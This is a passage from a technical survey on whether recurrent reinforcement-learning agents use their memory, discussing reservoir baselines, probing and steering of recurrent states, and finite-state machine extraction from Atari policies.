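If a state makes training harder, $e_1$ rises and $R$ can be negative, even though an agent with a memory could in principle have learned to ignore the state.

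The result also depends on how the experimenter removes the state. Leaving it out makes the network smaller, while holding it constant keeps the network the same size. Feeding in random values, as Lowe and colleagues did with their scrambled messages, adds noise that the new agent must learn to ignore. Using an untrained recurrent network still leaves the agent with a memory, so this comparison tests only whether training that network was worthwhile.

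### The car-racing scores

In the racing game used by Ha and Schmidhuber, the car earns points for each new piece of track and loses 0.1 points per frame. An average of 900 over 100 random tracks counts as solving the game. Their full agent scored 906 ± 21 (± is the spread across tracks). When the controller received only the 32 numbers describing the current frame, the car wobbled, missed sharp corners and scored 632 ± 251.

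The 274-point gap may not be due to memory alone, because the two controllers were not equally powerful. Both were linear, but the one without the state had 99 trained parameters and the full one had 867. Ha and Schmidhuber also trained a memoryless controller with a hidden layer of 40 units, which had 1,443 parameters and scored 788 ± 141. Adding the hidden layer therefore closed more than half of the gap without adding any memory.

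Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan later rebuilt the agent, left its recurrent network at its random initial weights, and trained only the controller. This version scored 870 ± 120, compared with 860 ± 120 for their version with a trained recurrent network. If each score is an average over 100 tracks, the 95% interval for the benefit of training the recurrent network runs from about −43 to 23 points. That interval accounts only for variation between tracks, and differences between training runs would widen it.

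Their explanation is that a single frame doesn't show the car's speed, but even a random recurrent network, like the reset LSTMs in Dai and colleagues' arm agents, has a fading memory from which the controller can learn to infer it.

The gap between 906 and 788 supports the claim that having a state is useful, but the scores of 860 and 870 give no evidence that training the recurrent network is useful. None of these scores can establish whether the finished agent uses its state, because they come from separately trained agents. An agent that outscored every possible memoryless policy would have to be using its memory, but 788 is only the better of two attempts at a memoryless controller.

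Ha and Schmidhuber suggest that their agent drives well because $h_t$ contains information about what is likely to happen next, which the controller can use directly. But the rebuilt agent drove just as well with a random network, which hasn't learned to forecast anything, so the forecasts may not be why the original agent drove well.

### Reservoir computing

Reservoir computing turns this surprise into a method. The designer creates a random recurrent network, never trains it, and trains only a readout on top. In the most common version, the echo state network, the state follows

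$$h_t=(1-\alpha)\,h_{t-1}+\alpha\tanh\big(W_{\text{in}}\,o_t+W_{\text{rec}}\,h_{t-1}+b\big)$$

where $W_{\text{in}}$, $W_{\text{rec}}$ and $b$ stay fixed and the leak rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly new input replaces old content.

The simplified recurrent unit from earlier, $h_t=(1-\alpha)h_{t-1}+\alpha o_t$, is enough to show how an untrained memory can reveal speed. Suppose $o_t$ is a position that increases by $v$ at every step. After a while, $h_t$ follows it at a constant distance:

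$$o_t-h_t=\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,v$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ the difference is exactly $v$, so a linear controller with weights of 1 and −1 can compute the speed. With $\alpha=0.2$ the difference is $4v$. The unit's leak rate hardly matters, because the trained readout can adjust for it. A reservoir contains hundreds of units, each with its own mixture of past inputs.

Designers usually want the reservoir to have the echo state property, which means that two copies with different starting states become identical if they receive the same inputs for long enough. The network above has this property if $W_{\text{rec}}$ shrinks every vector it multiplies. The reservoir's state then eventually depends on its recent inputs but not on its starting state.

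Chang and Futagami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convolutional Reservoir Computing*, used an untrained recurrent network, called a reservoir, in the racing game. A random convolutional network turned each frame into 512 features, which went into a random reservoir of 512 units. They trained only the linear controller, using the same kind of evolutionary algorithm as Ha and Schmidhuber. The controller scored 902 ± 21 with the reservoir, and 864 ± 79 when it was given only the current frame's 512 features.

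| Agent | Memory | Trained controller parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and Schmidhuber, linear | None | 99 | 632 ± 251 |
| Ha and Schmidhuber, hidden layer | None | 1,443 | 788 ± 141 |
| Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan | Trained | 867 | 860 ± 120 |
| Chang and Futagami | None | 1,539 | 864 ± 79 |
| Tallec, Blier and Kalainathan | Untrained | 867 | 870 ± 120 |
| Chang and Futagami | Untrained | 3,075 | 902 ± 21 |
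| Ha and Schmidhuber | Trained | 867 | 906 ± 21 |

Memory appears to add 274 points in Ha and Schmidhuber's first comparison but only 38 in Chang and Futagami's. Much of the 274-point gap probably reflects how little a linear controller can do with 32 numbers. In a second game, a fireball-dodging one, Chang and Futagami's agent survived 922 ± 450 steps with the reservoir and 832 ± 483 without it. With 100 episodes each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

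A random reservoir is the right baseline for any claim that a particular internal network matters, because adding almost any recurrent network gives the controller some memory, extra inputs and extra trained weights. To show that a trained world model or a worm's wiring diagram adds more than this, an experimenter has to compare it with random networks of the same size and leak rate, with similar connection density and strength, and find that it performs better. The comparison needs several random networks because some will perform better than others by chance.

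The trained and untrained networks should also have the same type of readout. Matsuki (2022), in *Deep Q-network using reservoir computing with multi-layered readout*, found that replacing a reservoir agent's linear readout with a multilayer one improved learning on four control tasks that require memory. A trained network with a multilayer readout could therefore outperform a reservoir with a linear readout even if its memory were no better.

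Agents with equal final scores can also differ in how fast they learn. Chang and Futagami's earlier paper on the racing agent, *Convolutional Reservoir Computing for World Models* (2019), reports that the reservoir agent needed about 400 generations of evolution to reach a stable high score, while Ha and Schmidhuber's design needed about 250. Training the recurrent network may have made the task easier for the controller to learn. But the reservoir agent also had more than three times as many controller weights to train, which could have slowed its learning.

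Random networks don't always work. In *Deep Neuroevolution of Recurrent and Discrete World Models*, Risi and Stanley (2019) gave the racing agent's image encoder and recurrent network random weights and evolved only the controller. None of three runs learned to drive. When they evolved all three parts, the best agent scored 903 ± 72. The failure doesn't show that the recurrent network needed training, because the encoder was random too. Chang and Futagami succeeded with random weights in both networks, but they used 16 times as many visual features and deliberately chose the scale of the recurrent weights.

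### A wrong model that still balances a pole

Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, use random equations, which are simpler than random networks, to study how accurate a world model has to be for balancing a pole on a cart. Near the upright position, a matrix of coefficients describes how the pole moves. They replace the true matrix with a random one, calculate the feedback that would stabilise a pole that moved this way, and apply the same feedback to the real pole. The real pole stays up for a wide variety of random matrices.

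A simplified version that ignores the cart's position shows why. Suppose the pole's angle $\theta$ and the control $u$ obey

$$\ddot\theta=10\,\theta-u,\qquad u=k_1\theta+k_2\dot\theta$$

The pole stays up if $k_1>10$ and $k_2>0$. A designer who wrongly believes the first coefficient is 15 and wants the pole to follow $\ddot\theta=-5\theta-4\dot\theta$ will choose $k_1=20$ and $k_2=4$. The real pole then follows $\ddot\theta=-10\theta-4\dot\theta$, which is also stable. This method works for any guess above 5, but a guess of 3 gives $k_1=8$, and the pole falls.

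So a policy's success is poor evidence that the model behind it was accurate. The result with the untrained racing memory is different, because the racing controller receives its random state at every step, while the random equations are used only in designing the policy.

Freeman and colleagues point out that most tasks are not this easy. Swinging the pole up from a hanging position is harder, and no linear policy can do it. For that task they trained a policy and a world model together on reward alone. At each step the policy received the real observation with probability $p$, and otherwise the model's output. The agents still solved the task with $p$ at 10%, and about half the time at 5%. When $p$ was high, the policy didn't need the model, and the model never learned the pole's dynamics. A component labelled "world model" can therefore have learned very little about the world.

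### The same games with and without full information

*POPGym Arcade* makes it possible to measure some of the error terms in the equation for $R$. Each of its seven games comes in a fully and a partially observable version with the same rules, actions and image size. Wang and colleagues trained a memoryless network and three networks with memory on both versions, at three difficulty levels and with five seeds each. The networks with memory were the LRU (linear recurrent unit), the MinGRU (a simplified GRU) and FART, a form of transformer that carries a fixed-size state. Averaging their published returns over the 21 combinations of game and difficulty gives:

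| Network | Fully observable | Partially observable |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| LRU | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| MinGRU | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| FART | 0.47 | 0.46 |

All three networks with memory beat the memoryless one under partial observability. With full observability, $G$ should be zero, so any gap reflects how well each network learned. In that setting, FART scored 0.20 less than the memoryless network, which suggests that adding it made learning much harder. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons without a fully observable control are unreliable.

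Reporting both gaps is safer than subtracting one from the other, because subtraction is valid only if FART's learning problems lower its score by the same amount in both versions. Subtraction would turn FART's advantage of 0.08 under partial observability into $0.08-(-0.20)=0.28$, the largest benefit of the three. On the hardest level of Navigator, a treasure-hunting game, FART scored −0.45 with full observability and −0.41 without it, while the memoryless network scored 0.94 and −0.07. Subtraction would give FART's memory a benefit of 1.05 points there, even though FART scored lower than the memoryless network both times.

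The LRU beat the memoryless network by 0.04 even with full observability. More than half of that gap comes from a pole-balancing game with noisy readings, though Wang and colleagues treat the gap as a side effect of adding the LRU. As the game got harder, the memoryless network's score dropped from 0.94 to 0.70, while the LRU's stayed at 0.97 or above. Combining several noisy readings is a legitimate use of memory, so $G$ is probably above zero in this "fully observable" game.

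A card game in the same collection shows how a retraining control can fail. The agent must watch a sequence of cards and replay it in reverse. All four networks scored between 0.20 and 0.27 in both versions and at every difficulty. They apparently never learned to play the game, even when they could see everything they needed, so the similar scores aren't evidence that it doesn't require memory.

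The inputs also differed, since the networks with memory received the agent's previous action along with the image features and the memoryless network didn't. In some tasks the last action is most of what an agent needs to remember, as in the earlier example with two identical-looking states. Giving the memoryless network the last action too would make the comparison fairer.

### Frozen and trained memories in 2026

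In their 2026 study of whether recurrent networks need training, Wang and colleagues compared GRUs and LRUs trained in the usual way with identical ones frozen at their initial weights. In their simplest task, the agent sees one bit, then only zeros, and must report the bit at the end, so an agent without memory can only guess. The trained LRU always answered correctly after delays of up to 512 steps, the frozen LRU after up to 256, and both the trained and frozen GRUs after up to 128.

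They then tested larger sets of tasks, with ten seeds for the first two rows and five for the last:

| Tasks | Trained LRU | Frozen LRU | Trained GRU | Frozen GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 memory tasks from POPGym | 0.458 | 0.464 | about 0.435 | 0.386 |
| 7 robot-control tasks with positions or velocities hidden | 831.9 | 791.8 | 842.8 | 772.9 |
| 4 games from *POPGym Arcade* | 0.624 | 0.694 | 0.676 | 0.643 |

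Training the GRU raised the average score in all three rows, by between 5% and 13%. Training the LRU helped only with robot control, and in the last row the frozen LRU scored higher than the trained one. Unless that difference is chance, training must have made the LRU worse, since it could have kept its initial weights.

Similar scores would mean little if the tasks didn't require memory. *POPGym Arcade* includes results that allow a rough check of this for the last row. On the easiest level of the same four games, memoryless agents averaged about 0.32 and LRU agents about 0.62. The LRU average is very close to the 0.624 in the newer study, so the conditions were probably similar. If so, even the frozen networks scored roughly twice as high as the memoryless agents.

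The LRU does so well untrained because its designers carefully chose the distribution of its random initial weights. Each entry of the state is multiplied by a fixed number $\lambda$ at every step, so after $k$ steps a past input has shrunk by a factor of $|\lambda|^k$. After 256 steps, almost nothing is left with $|\lambda|=0.9$, about 8% remains with 0.99, and about 77% with 0.999. A good initialisation includes some entries with $|\lambda|$ close to 1, so the state can retain old inputs without having to learn this in training.

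The frozen agents also had more trained components around their memory than the untrained racing agent did. Each frozen layer fed into a small trainable layer, and training these layers raised the frozen LRU's score on the POPGym tasks from 0.392 to 0.464. In the image-based games, the encoder that fed the memory was also trained, and an encoder can learn to present information in a form that a fixed memory retains. The state's contents were therefore partly learned, even though the recurrent weights were untrained.

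Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which agents with frozen recurrent networks failed at counting tasks. A fading memory is poorly suited to counting because an old event must add as much to the total as a recent one.

### Size, tuning and seeds

Comparing trained networks with frozen ones controls for size unusually well. On the POPGym tasks, the trained and frozen GRU agents both have 1,119,746 parameters and differ only in how many of those parameters are trained. Memoryless agents, by contrast, are usually smaller than the agents they are compared with. Adding a hidden layer to the memoryless agent, as Ha and Schmidhuber did, is a good remedy, and it changed their result considerably.

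Even a comparison between models of equal size may not hold at other sizes. Freeman and colleagues trained new policies for the swing-up task using their reward-trained world models as simulators. With 120 hidden units, some of these models produced better policies than a model trained explicitly to predict the next observation. Their advantage disappeared when the researchers made the predictive model ten times wider.

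Using the same training settings for every network isn't necessarily fair either, since a learning rate that suits one may be poor for another. For *POPGym Arcade*, Wang and colleagues adapted settings from the paper that introduced the learning algorithm they used. A proper search for each network would have taken too much computing, since their roughly 1,000 runs already took about 98 days on one graphics card. FART's poor results with full observability may partly reflect unsuitable settings.

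Five seeds can also leave a lot of uncertainty. On the hardest fully observable level of Navigator, the MinGRU averaged 0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.45 across seeds, which gives a 95% interval from about −0.43 to 0.69. The memoryless network scored 0.94 with almost no variation. The MinGRU clearly did worse, but the average gap could be anywhere from about 0.25 to 1.4 points.

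## Decoding the state: information that is present but may not be used

Comparing trained networks with frozen ones shows how much the recurrent weights matter, but not what the recurrent state contains. To find that out, researchers train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some fact about the episode from that state. In a T-Maze, for example, a probe could use the state at the crossroads to predict whether the treasure is up or down.

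The experimenter freezes the agent, lets it play, and logs its state $h_i$ at many steps along with the fact of interest $z_i$. If the fact is a number, a linear probe minimises

$$\sum_i\big(w^\top h_i+b-z_i\big)^2$$

on some of the episodes, and the experimenter reports its error on the others. For categories such as left, centre and right, logistic regression replaces least squares. Each episode has to go entirely into the training set or entirely into the test set. Neighbouring steps are nearly identical, so a probe that had seen one could easily get the next one right.

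This procedure does not use the agent's readout weights. Setting them all to zero after the logging would stop the agent from responding to its state but leave the probe's score unchanged. A successful probe therefore shows that the state contains the information and that a simple rule can extract it, but does not show that the policy uses it.

A probe's accuracy also needs to be compared with the accuracy of a good guess. Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict from their blind agent's state whether its last action had caused a collision. The probe was right 98% of the time on new data, and still managed 96% with only ten of the 3,072 state entries. They compare this with 50% for random guessing. But if only one step in ten ended in a collision, a probe that always answered "no collision" would score 90%. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, corrects for this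 with a measure called recovery:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{acc}-\text{maj}}{1-\text{maj}}$$

Here acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. If one step in ten has a collision, maj is 90%, so an accuracy of 98% is a recovery of 80%.

### What the observation already shows

A recurrent state usually contains much of the current observation, so a probe can succeed even if the agent remembers nothing. The control is to train the same probe on the current observation alone. In terms of mutual information,

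$$I(z;\,o,h)=I(z;\,o)+I(z;\,h\mid o)$$

The first term on the right is the information about $z$ in the observation, and the second is the information the state adds. To estimate the second term, the experimenter can train one probe on $o$ and another on $o$ and $h$ together, then measure how much the average log loss falls. At the crossroads of a T-Maze, the observation is the same in every episode, so the first term is zero, and if the second probe predicts $z$ perfectly, the second term is one bit.

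This control changed the interpretation of probes on an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft. The agent is a transformer with about 5 million parameters that acts on a buffer of past observations rather than a conventional recurrent state. To look for the agent's current goal in its activations, researchers trained linear probes to predict the next achievement it would complete, the next item it would gather or craft, and the next square it would interact with. The probes were accurate, but so were probes on the raw observation, because what the player sees and carries often makes the next move obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations didn't make the agent pursue other goals.

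The investigators concluded that the agent doesn't represent these goals linearly, but the baseline supports only the narrower conclusion that the probes found nothing about the goals beyond what the observation shows. A network could still work out a goal from the observation and act on it. The failed steering also doesn't show that the agent was incapable of pursuing other goals. When the investigators fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as hunting cows, and transplanted the most-changed 1% of the weights into the original, the original did as well as the copies at the new tasks.

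### What an untrained network already stores

A recurrent network with random weights keeps a fading memory of its inputs, as the untrained racing agents did. A probe can therefore decode past events from a network that has learned nothing. Running the same probe on an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the probe's success comes from this memory.

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, found that this baseline can be high. They trained GRUs with 50 units to predict reward in two tasks from experiments on mice, in which a smell signals that a drink will arrive 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In the second task, one drink in ten never comes. The researchers calculated the correct belief over the task's hidden situations at every moment, then fitted a linear probe to predict it from the network's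 state.

The probe explained 61% of the variance in the belief in the first task and 67% in the second. With untrained networks it explained 38% and 41%, so more than half of the apparent belief information was there before training. The information that training added may not have been necessary for estimating future reward. In the second task, networks with only two units also learned to estimate it accurately, although their states contained much less information about the belief. All these networks only predict reward, so the results may not apply to policies, which choose actions.

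Training can also leave information in the state that the agent had no reason to use. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained GRU agents to make soup with a partner in the cooking game Overcooked. Partners differed in how fast they were at two jobs, and the agent could choose which job its partner did. Linear probes predicted the partner's speeds from the agent's state more accurately as each episode went on.

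The same was true, to a lesser degree, of agents that had trained with a single, unchanging partner. These agents never had a chance to learn to treat fast and slow partners differently, so the information decoded by the probes was probably a by-product of keeping track of the kitchen.

Decoding was most accurate for agents that had trained with varied partners and controlled who did which job. These agents also gave their partners suitable jobs more reliably, as one would expect if they used the information. But Mon-Williams and colleagues didn't test this by altering the state. Their baseline was a probe trained on random numbers, and a probe of almost any network that retains some of its observations would beat that.

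### Belief information and return

Lambrechts and colleagues compared agents' returns with the mutual information, in bits, between the recurrent state and the correct belief. Unlike a linear probe, this measure includes information that is in the state in a complicated form. The researchers estimated it with another neural network. They trained five types of recurrent network by Q-learning, four times each, on two versions of the T-Maze and two of Mountain Hike, a task in which a walker must reach a summit using only noisy altitude readings. Return and mutual information both rose during training, and they were correlated in every task:

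| Task | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, 50-cell corridor | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze with some random moves | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown starting direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

These results show that learning to predict return can be enough to make a network store information about the belief, even though it isn't explicitly trained to do so. They are weaker evidence that the stored information causes the higher return, because the correlations include networks at different stages of training, and training could increase both without one causing the other.

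The correlations also don't show how much of the information affects the agent's actions. The T-Maze has 51 positions before the final turn and two layouts, so the state can contain at most $\log_2 102\approx6.67$ bits about the belief. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits. But an agent can act perfectly if it remembers the layout and sees whether it is at the start, in the corridor or at the crossroads, which takes only about 1.3 bits. The other 5.4 of the possible 6.67 bits give its exact position in the corridor, where the best action is always to keep going. Storing the position can still help a Q-network, because the return it must predict depends on how many steps are left.

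The maximum return in this task is itself proof that an agent uses its memory, whatever the mutual information.

Lambrechts and colleagues also gave the agents noisy readings of irrelevant variables that drifted at random. Information about these variables fell during training but didn't disappear. In the T-Maze with four irrelevant variables, a GRU's state still contained more information about them than about the relevant variables after the agent had learned to play optimally. Mutual information also doesn't depend on scale, so it stays the same if one entry of the state is made a thousand times smaller, although a readout with fixed weights would then barely respond to that entry.

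### Steering along the decoded direction

To test whether the policy uses the information, the experimenter can edit the state so that the probe's output changes, then check whether the agent's behaviour changes to match. With a linear probe, this means adding a multiple of its weight vector to the state, as Bush and colleagues did with their Sokoban agent. The control adds a random vector of the same length. Only behaviour changes that match the new output count as evidence, because any large enough disturbance could make the agent act differently. For example, if the edit changes the probe's output from "treasure down" to "treasure up", the agent should turn up at the crossroads.

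In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* (2026), Cao ran this test on two agents in a 9×7 grid with three corridors. Each agent knows its own goal but not its partner's, and both lose reward if they collide. At step 4, a probe on one agent's cell state identified the partner's intended corridor 75.5% of the time. The probe's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance level, to 0.903 by step 5.

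By then the partner may already have been in its corridor or close to it, so a probe on the current frame might have scored just as well. Cao doesn't report this baseline, and without it the scores can't show that the agent remembered anything. The two agents also shared weights, which Cao regards as a serious confound. The low score at the start suggests that sharing weights didn't alone reveal the partner's goal, but sharing them may have made the partner unusually easy to predict.

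Cao then added the probe's vector to the cell state, scaled to match the size of the state. The action probabilities shifted slightly at that step, but the longer course of play stayed the same. Only the vector for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random vector, by a factor of 1.35. Comparison with a random vector is a weak test, because the cell state has 2,016 entries, and in that many dimensions a random vector is nearly at right angles to any given direction, with a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{2016}\approx0.02$.

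Cao's explanation is that the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor isn't the one the policy uses. Another possibility is that a false belief about the partner only makes the agent wait for a step or two, since it has to reach its own goal whatever its partner does. The agent could also see its partner move, so the next observation might have corrected the injected belief almost at once.

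### Why a failed injection is ambiguous

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show how a probe can decode a fact almost perfectly and still find the wrong direction for steering. They divide the network's activations into principal components, which are directions that vary without being correlated with each other. If component $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$ and covariance $c_i$ with the fact, the probe's weight on it is

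$$w_i=\frac{c_i}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda/n}$$

where $n$ is the number of samples and $\lambda$ is a penalty on large weights. Without a penalty, a direction in which the activations hardly vary can get an enormous weight because of a tiny covariance.

Suppose a recurrent state has two entries. The policy acts on the first, $h_1$, which is the fact $z$ (standard deviation 1) plus noise (standard deviation 0.3). It ignores the second, $h_2=0.001\,z$, which is a tiny exact copy. The best probe without a penalty is $1000\,h_2$. It decodes $z$ perfectly, but steering along it changes only $h_2$, so the agent's action stays the same and $z$ appears unused. With a penalty of $\lambda/n=0.01$, the probe's weights become 0.909 on $h_1$ and 0.009 on $h_2$. This probe explains only 92% of the variance in $z$, but steering along it changes $h_1$, which the policy uses.

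Emneby and colleagues found this pattern in a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a hidden process. An unpenalised probe had about 40 times less decoding error than a penalised one, but about 110 times more error when used to steer the output. Testing the probes on new data didn't reveal the problem, because the unpenalised probe still decoded better. In the language model Llama-2-7B, steering with an unpenalised probe for people's birth years was no better than leaving the model alone, while a penalised probe roughly halved the error.

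They recommend choosing the penalty that gives the best steering. An experimenter who does this should measure the effect on episodes that were not used to choose the penalty, since the best of many attempts will look good partly by chance.

*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a similar improvement in language models when probes can use only directions that strongly affect later layers. These probes often steered about as well as the simpler method of subtracting the average activations without the concept from the average with it. For a recurrent state, the equivalent is the average state when the treasure is up minus the average when it is down. In the two-entry example, this difference would point almost entirely along $h_1$.

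Even with a better direction, an edit that leaves the action unchanged is ambiguous. The edit may be too small to overturn a strong preference, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the policy's state or in the observation. The information may also make no difference to the best action at that moment.

The edit may also fade before it has much effect. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, studied recurrent agents that attempt the same maze or game several times and keep their state between attempts. After a few attempts, the state settles into a repeating loop. When the researchers disturbed the state, it soon returned to the loop. An injected belief could disappear in the same way, even if the policy uses that part of its state. Similar behaviours also had loops of similar shape, but this correlation doesn't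 show that a loop's shape determines the behaviour.

A failed injection is more convincing if the same code can steer an agent known to rely on its memory, and if optimizing directly for a direction that changes the behaviour also fails. The replacements described earlier are a better test of whether the agent ignores its whole state, because they don't depend on finding the right direction.

### Interventions that changed behaviour

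Some recent interventions have worked, including the edits by Bush and colleagues that sent a Sokoban agent along a needlessly long route. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that, for each of seven physical quantities, a linear direction steered OpenVLA-OFT, a robot policy without a recurrent state. The researchers could find each direction with a probe if they also accounted for how the part of the network that produces the actions would respond.

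Allchin tested steering on recurrent agents that control a hidden automaton, a simple machine that changes state with each symbol it receives. The agent chooses about half the symbols, and the rest are random. It sees every symbol but never the automaton's state, and it earns a reward if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. The policies were GRUs with 128 units, trained with PPO.

In one task, the sequence has to end in 101. A probe could decode the automaton's state well, but this alone is weak evidence of learning, because that state depends only on the last three symbols, which an untrained GRU could probably also retain. Allchin edited the GRU's state along the decoded direction in five agents trained from different seeds. The agent's preferred action changed to the predicted one in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the seed, compared with 4% to 7% for edits of the same size in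 a random direction. Three of the five agents were above the random level. The other two may not have used the information, or the probe may have missed the direction they used.

The results were more consistent in seven policies that Allchin trained with an additional loss for predicting the automaton's true state. Steering along the decoded direction produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for a random direction. But the additional loss trains the network to make the automaton's state easy to decode, so agents trained on reward alone may be harder to steer.

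## Extracting a state machine: policies that ignore what they see

Extracting a finite-state machine, unlike probing, doesn't require the experimenter to guess in advance which facts to look for. The experimenter replaces the network's continuous memory with a list of discrete states and its observations with a list of symbols, then writes out the whole policy as a table. If the table is small enough, the experimenter can tell from its layout whether the policy uses its memory, its observations or both.

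Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, developed a way to extract a state machine from a trained recurrent policy. They let the agent play and logged its recurrent states and its observation features, which are the output of its image-processing layers. They then trained two small bottleneck networks, one for states and one for features. Each network compresses a vector into a short code and reconstructs the vector from it. Each entry of the code is −1, 0 or 1, so a code with $B$ entries has $3^B$ possible values, of which a trained agent visits only a few.

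Next, they insert both bottlenecks into the policy, so that every state and feature vector passes through its code. If the reconstruction errors spoil the agent's play, they fine-tune the combined network to match the original's action probabilities. Running this network produces a list of transitions:

$$\hat h_t=\delta(\hat h_{t-1},\hat o_t),\qquad a_t=\hat\pi(\hat h_t)$$

This is a Moore machine, a state machine in which each state has a fixed output, here an action. Finally, a standard algorithm merges equivalent states, and Koul and colleagues also merge observation symbols that always cause the same transitions.

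### Reading the table

The table has a row for each previous state and a column for each observation symbol, and each cell contains the next state. If only one column remains, observations can't affect the policy, so it is open-loop, meaning it plays a fixed sequence of actions. If all the rows are identical, the next state depends only on the current observation, so the policy is memoryless.

Koul and colleagues tested the method on invented tasks in which the agent must identify which of four hidden modes is active at each step. In Amnesia, the current observation is enough. In Blind, the observations are useless, so the agent has to count steps, and in Tracker it needs both the observation and the count. Extraction produced the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 tests, with 4 states and 4 symbols for Amnesia, 10 states and 1 symbol for Blind, and 10 states and 4 symbols for Tracker.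 The remaining test produced a Tracker machine with 50 states and 98% accuracy.

They then extracted machines from six Atari agents, each with a 32-unit GRU that received one frame at a time. The ranges cover four combinations of code sizes:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States | Observation symbols | What the machine uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 | Observations |
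| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 | Memory |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 | Both |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 | Both |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 | Both |

The Bowling agent plays an opening sequence and then repeats a loop of actions. Koul and colleagues group Freeway with Bowling as a policy that uses only memory, but the Freeway machine has a single state, so it stores no memory and presses "up" at every step. DQN scored about 30 in Freeway, so responding to the traffic would probably have improved the agent's score.

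The results for Bowling and Freeway are the most convincing in the table. Both machines had a single observation symbol even before merging, and neither needed fine-tuning, so inserting the bottleneck also served as an ablation. The recurrent layer kept its original weights and received the same feature vector at every step, and the policy scored as well as before.

The Breakout and Space Invaders machines are less faithful. Before fine-tuning they scored 25–85 and 365–520 respectively, so the final machines describe partly retrained networks that still play worse than the originals. Part of the loss comes from rare situations. For example, the Breakout machine doesn't press "fire", which is required to continue after clearing the first wall.

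### When every game is the same

It is puzzling that a memoryless policy can win every point in Pong, because one frame doesn't show which way the ball is heading. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that the original Atari console had no source of randomness. In the standard emulator, every game starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore score highly by memorising a sequence of actions.

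If the agent also picks its preferred action every time, it plays the same game over and over. A picture of the ball in a certain place may then occur with only one heading, so the picture is enough to determine the heading. The recurrent state or the step number would work just as well, since each identifies the same moment in the game.

This makes the extracted table hard to interpret, because most of its cells are blank. Suppose a game shows frames A, B, C and D in that order, and the agent goes up, up, down, up. If the agent is in a different recurrent state before each frame, a table with a row for each state and a column for each frame has 16 cells, and the game fills only four. Filling the rest so that each row is constant gives a counter that ignores the screen. Making each column constant instead gives a memoryless policy. Both reproduce the game exactly. The memoryless version needs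 only two states, one per action, so an algorithm that looks for the fewest states will choose it. Koul and colleagues recorded only the transitions they saw, and the merging algorithm they cite was designed for tables with gaps.

In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) examined machines before merging and looked for decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. One of their Boxing machines had 1,274 states and no decision points. After merging, it had 19 states, all of them decision points, so merging had created an apparent dependence on the screen. The labels "memoryless" for Pong and "both" for Boxing in the table above could have arisen in the same way.

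### Pruning away the observations

Danesh and colleagues then tested whether the remaining decision points mattered. At each one, they removed the least-used branch, sent the machine down the most-used branch instead, and measured its score. If the score held up, the removal became permanent, and they tried the next branch. They did this for seven deterministic Atari games and three control tasks with random variation, using two code sizes for each:

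| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Breakout | 4–5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 34–43 | 0 | 3,060 | 3,060–3,080 |
| Pong | 0–2 | 0 | 21 | 21 |
| Seaquest | 18–46 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 35–102 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| CartPole | 6–7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
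| Acrobot | 9–79 | 2 | −77.1 | −80.7 to −79.9 |
| LunarLander | 195–249 | 184–230 | 180–205 | 172–197 |

Every Atari policy tested could be pruned to an open-loop policy, which ignores its observations, without losing points. The result was the same when the experiment was repeated with R2D2, which scored far higher in several games, including about 51,000 in Space Invaders.

In the Pong machine that Danesh and colleagues examined most closely, the agent chose between three loops of moves at the start of each point. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even points. When they removed this decision and kept only one loop, the agent still won every point. They compare the decision to a driver choosing between two equally good routes according to whether the temperature is an odd or even number.

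That driver does use the thermometer, so showing that an input can be pruned doesn't show that the policy did not use it. Before pruning, the Pong agent's actions depended on what it saw, even though its score didn't. This is an example of what we earlier called reliance in action without reliance in return.

If the game and the agent are both deterministic, a fixed sequence with the same score must also exist, because one can record the agent's moves and play them back. This works even for an agent that tracks the ball and would cope with any change in its path. Danesh and colleagues accept that such sequences exist, but argue that a network needn't have learned one. In Pong, their pruning does show more than the existence of a sequence, since a single loop works for both odd and even points. It shows less in Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent took most branches only once per game.

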